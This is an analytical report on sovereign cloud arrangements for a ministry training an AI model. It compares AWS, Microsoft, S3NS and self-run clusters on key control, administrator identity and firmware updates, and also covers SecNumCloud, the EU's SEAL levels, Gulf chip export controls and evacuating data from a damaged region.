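The organisation that writes an update normally signs it too, so the third row also shows whose signature the machines accept. For GPU firmware, that is NVIDIA in every column. Customers of the first two clouds can move their root keys outside the provider's control. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* limits this to stored data.

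Many AI customers would decide based on the row on GPUs. In May 2026 AWS (2026) brought servers with up to eight L4 GPUs to its European cloud. Each L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a full server has 192. A server with eight B300s, the chip the ministry wants, has 2.1 terabytes, about eleven times as much, and its connection to other servers is 64 times as fast. When AWS (2026) listed the regions with B300 servers in August, none was in Europe, but one was GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for the American government and its contractors.

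The European cloud also lacked tools for checking a machine before sending it keys. AWS's *How Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2) differs* lists AMD's confidential VMs, Amazon's own isolated "enclaves" and its virtual security chip as unavailable there, along with Capacity Blocks, the service for reserving GPUs for a training run. AWS relies instead on its Nitro hardware, which it says gives its staff no technical means of reading a customer's data. The British security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. That review offers some assurance, but the ministry couldn't make the release of a key depend on it.

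*S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an entry in the Cloud Landscape directory, lists H100s, which are a generation older than the B300 but suitable for training. Azure Local supports the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell chip without NVLink that is better suited to running a finished model than to training a large one. Google and NVIDIA have offered Blackwell servers for Google Distributed Cloud since 2025, but most customers buy the product for much smaller sites, so a 1,024-GPU order would be unusual.

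### The ministry under each arrangement

If the government of B ordered its companies to stop serving the ministry, the added controls on a cloud like Microsoft's would make no difference. Microsoft would have promised to fight the order in court, but the cluster would be off in the meantime.

AWS (2025) describes its European cloud in the contract terms as "designed to operate independently and indefinitely" without any connection to infrastructure outside the EU. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* says that in exceptional cases its EU staff can use a copy of the source code to maintain the services. This would help only if they also had signing keys that the machines accept. The design handles a lost connection very well, but it protects less well against an order to Amazon itself. Readers quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would stop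 Amazon's headquarters or the US government from having the cloud disabled.

The owner of a German GmbH, the type of company Amazon used, can normally give its managing directors binding instructions, though they don't have to follow one that would break the law. Amazon has written extra rights for the directors and an advisory board into the company's articles, and it promises customers 12 months' notice of any important change to the articles unless the law requires the change. AWS also promises 12 months' notice before closing the region, but if the law requires the closure, it owes customers only as much warning as is reasonably practicable. The ministry would therefore rely on managing directors in Germany to refuse an instruction from the company that appointed them.

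When a partner like S3NS runs the cloud, nobody whom B's government can instruct is able to turn the machines off. Google Cloud says the partner's cloud has no connection to its own. Google could still stop sending updates, and after a month S3NS would be missing about 410,000 component updates, some of them security fixes. Its 200 staff could write the most urgent fixes themselves from the source code, if the licence still allowed it, but they couldn't replace Google's engineers for long. The ministry would have months to move, perhaps a year, whereas a customer of an ordinary cloud would have minutes.

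A disconnected cloud would decline in much the same way. Before signing, the ministry would need to check that all licences stay valid without contact with the provider. On a self-run cluster there is no provider to order, and the open-source projects would keep publishing their code. Hardware would be the weak point. If 5% of the GPUs failed each year, the ministry would need about 50 spares to last a year without new deliveries.

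The ranking changes slightly if the order is for the citizens' records. American courts could almost certainly reach data held by Amazon's German companies, and AWS states in its contract that it will disclose the minimum required if it exhausts its objections. Google has no access to S3NS's data, so it has nothing to produce. A US court could try to reach Thales, the French parent, through its US subsidiaries, but it would need more evidence of control than in Amazon's case.

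The AWS and S3NS arrangements exclude the engineers in country C because both allow only local staff. Microsoft's arrangement lets them work under supervision. On a self-run cluster, the ministry chooses its own administrators but may still need to call NVIDIA for support.

A partner-operated cloud would therefore be the ministry's strongest rented option in a dispute, but the ministry would probably have to accept older GPUs and a longer training run. Buying the 128 servers would give it better chips and more control, provided it could hire people to run them.

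### SecNumCloud

Governments have begun to write their own tests, so that a supplier can't simply call itself sovereign. France's test is SecNumCloud, a qualification from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. French authorities must use qualified services for particularly sensitive data. S3NS qualified on 17 December 2025, after meeting hundreds of requirements. Bleu expected to qualify in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*.

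The rules treat the three powers unevenly:

- *Identity.* ANSSI examines who the administrators are, where they work and which subcontractors they use. Administrators need dedicated, isolated workstations.
- *Keys.* The provider must encrypt data widely, but it may hold the keys itself.
- *Updates.* The provider must control changes to the service. The software may come from abroad, and S3NS built its quarantine to keep taking Google's updates within the rules.

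The ownership rules are the strictest. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. This excludes Amazon's German companies, regardless of their staff and machines. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government says the qualification ensures that operators aren't subject to foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. ANSSI likewise states, in a decision for another provider, that the service offers protection from non-European law. The decision is valid for three years, and auditors check qualified services annually.

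SecNumCloud therefore protects well against orders to hand over data but less well against orders to cut off supplies. ANSSI could hardly have banned foreign software and chips, because almost no service would then qualify.

### The European Commission's levels

The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, measures dependence on suppliers too. It was written for the Commission's own purchases, starting with a tender worth up to €180 million, but other buyers can use it. Each service gets a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each of eight objectives:

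| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Parties outside the EU have exclusive control |
| SEAL-1 | EU law applies formally, but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, but important outside dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Parties outside the EU have only marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | The EU has full control and no critical outside dependencies |

A buyer sets minimum levels and rejects any bid that misses one. The remaining bids get a weighted score that counts towards their quality. Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. Strategy, operations and technology count for 15% each; law, data and security for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%.

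The Commission wants the customer alone to have effective control over cryptographic access to its data, which goes further than SecNumCloud. For identity and administration, it looks at whether staff in the EU can run and support the service without the foreign vendor. For updates, it considers who develops the software, where the firmware comes from, and which jurisdiction the firmware falls under.

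The minimum levels matter more than the score. A partner-operated cloud that earned full marks for everything except supply chain and technology, where it earned 40%, would score 65 + 0.4 × 35 = 79%. That looks excellent for a service that depends on a single American company for its software. Only a minimum level for those two objectives would reveal this dependence.

Abilian, a French open-source software company, has published unofficial scores that show the same effect. It gives Bleu 94 of 125 points for resilience to a cut-off but only SEAL-2, because Microsoft supplies the core software and updates. Abilian says it has low confidence in that rating. It gives S3NS SEAL-4 for the location of the legal entity and SEAL-3 for control over the product's future development. Abilian sells European open-source software, so it benefits if buyers take such distinctions seriously.

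No cluster built on NVIDIA GPUs could reach SEAL-4 for its supply chain. This includes self-run clusters, though they would do very well on operations.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The main aims, which it had announced in April 2025, were to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to have the most critical public services use secure European cloud capacity. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both still approve the text, so it doesn't yet impose any duties concerning keys, identity or updates. If the ministry were in the EU, it would have to put such requirements in its own contract for now, and the Commission's framework is a reasonable place to copy them from.

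### Sovereignty washing

Critics accuse the large providers of "sovereignty washing", which means selling dependence as independence. Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree. They found that the products offer real improvements, such as local control over operations, but more often rearrange a country's dependence on American companies than remove it. The obvious alternatives to one American supplier are other American suppliers, and a customer who builds everything on NVIDIA's software would have to rewrite a lot of code to use another company's chips.

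In France, the criticism extends to the partner-operated clouds. In a published question to the government, a member of the Assemblée nationale called S3NS and Bleu "hybrid" offers that remain dependent on American technology behind a French appearance. That is true of the software, but it is not a fair description of who can read the data or switch off the machines at S3NS. The company's owner and staff are French, and it decides for itself what to install.

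Providers defend their clouds first on security. Microsoft concedes that private clouds give customers the strongest control, but says they don't match the public cloud on cost, scalability, speed of innovation, security or reliability. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but a self-run cluster is hard to staff. To keep two administrators on duty at all hours, the ministry must cover 336 hours a week, which takes ten people working 35 hours each, before holidays and illness. They must also be skilled enough to stop intruders whom much larger companies have failed to stop. The counterargument is that Microsoft's large staff didn't prevent the theft of its signing key, which exposed 22 organisations at once. A small operator makes more mistakes, but they don't expose that many organisations together.

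Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign clouds are more expensive and complicated to run than the ordinary cloud. But a ministry that trains for three weeks a year would pay for its own 1,024 GPUs during the other forty-nine, unless it shared them with other departments.

Access to the best chips is the providers' strongest argument, but it is hard for Amazon to make because its European cloud had only L4 GPUs. Local operators can buy NVIDIA's newest systems directly. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, NVIDIA's sovereign projects account for about $30 billion of its revenue, or 14%, and have given many local developers their first access to such GPUs. NVIDIA promises these customers that foreign authorities will have no legal power over their work. That is mostly true of data stored with a domestic operator, but NVIDIA, its exports and its signing keys remain subject to American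 law.

The term "sovereignty washing" best fits sellers who present residency as proof of sovereignty, and fits poorly when a seller states plainly which powers the customer gets. The ministry could ask each bidder to fill in its own column of the comparison table and state how each entry would change on the day B's government forbade the service.

### American control over chips in the Gulf

The United States has the opposite worry about data centres in the Gulf. It wants to export chips there without losing control over who uses them, mainly because Chinese companies might obtain the chips or rent time on them.

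In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and provide American-managed cloud services from them. The Emirati company G42 builds the first large project there, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

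Like the ministry, the US government thus wants to know who admits users, who employs the administrators and who could switch the service off. It wants those parties to be American, although the building and the electricity are Emirati. G42's cloud company, Core42, meanwhile presents itself as the region's sovereign alternative to the American providers and promises to keep government data under national jurisdiction.

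The two aims are compatible up to a point. An American operator can check each customer's identity and measure how much computing it uses without reading its data, and a Gulf government can hold its own root keys. They conflict when the US government wants to know what a customer is training. Usage figures may show that the customer is running a very large job, but not whether the job is for a weather model or a weapon design. The customer would have to let the US government inspect its data or ask to be trusted.

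Countries that want the newest chips in large numbers have little choice, although Americans who support these conditions can say that a country that dislikes them is free to buy other chips. A Gulf government that accepts the terms gets a data centre that Washington can halt by withdrawing a licence. That may still be a good bargain, but it doesn't give the ministry the kind of sovereignty it needs.

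### Leaving a damaged region

The 2026 drone strikes on AWS's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain did more damage than most customers plan for. A cloud region normally consists of several *availability zones*, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one. Customers commonly design their systems to survive the loss of one zone, but Stark and Wilkie report that the strikes significantly impaired two of the Emirati region's three zones.

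The region also had GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6e instances now available in the UAE region* (2026) announced in February that servers with up to eight L40S GPUs were available there. A customer using them for confidential work would have had to move that work abroad to find replacements, which a data residency rule might have forbidden.

If the ministry's data centre in country A were damaged in the same way, the training job could resume abroad only after several steps. The ministry, or a minister, must decide that the records may leave the country, and the provider must supply the machines. The holders of the ministry's key must let the new site use it, and an administrator must change the key service's policy and redirect the logins. If the provider controls the last two steps, it can evacuate the data without asking the ministry. With the ministry's officials in control of those steps,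 nobody can evacuate the data if the strike has cut the officials' telephones.

The data has to be abroad before the site is damaged. Copying 200 terabytes of records at 10 gigabits a second would take about 44 hours, assuming the damaged site still had power and a working connection. The ministry could keep an encrypted copy abroad in peacetime and hold back the key, so that the copy was unreadable until officials released the key.

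Keys don't always move easily either. AWS lets customers create root keys that work in several regions, but external keys can't do this. The ministry would need a second external key for the second region, and would have to re-encrypt the copy under that key while the first region was still working. The process is simpler for keys in Microsoft's own HSMs. According to Microsoft's *General Availability*, a customer can extend its HSM to a second region, and the keys are then replicated automatically. The ministry also needs a duplicate of the key manager in its basement, because the original may be in the same city as the data centre.

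Isolation, the main selling point of a sovereign cloud, makes evacuation harder. Amazon's European cloud opened with a single region, in Brandenburg, and the smaller sites planned for Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal will be attached to that region. A customer who had to leave Brandenburg for Amazon's ordinary cloud would need new accounts, permissions and keys, and would lose the isolation it had paid for. A self-run cluster is even harder to evacuate, since the ministry is unlikely to own a second one.

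Stark and Wilkie found that existing certification schemes concentrate on normal operation and seldom specify who may order a move when a provider is unavailable or a border obstructs the move. Estonia addressed part of this problem in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonian state databases. The treaty protects the site from Luxembourg's authorities much as an embassy is protected. Country A could make a similar agreement with a country it trusts, preferably one other than B. It would still have to find 1,024 free GPUs there at short notice, and the ministry might have to delay the training while it restored access to the records.
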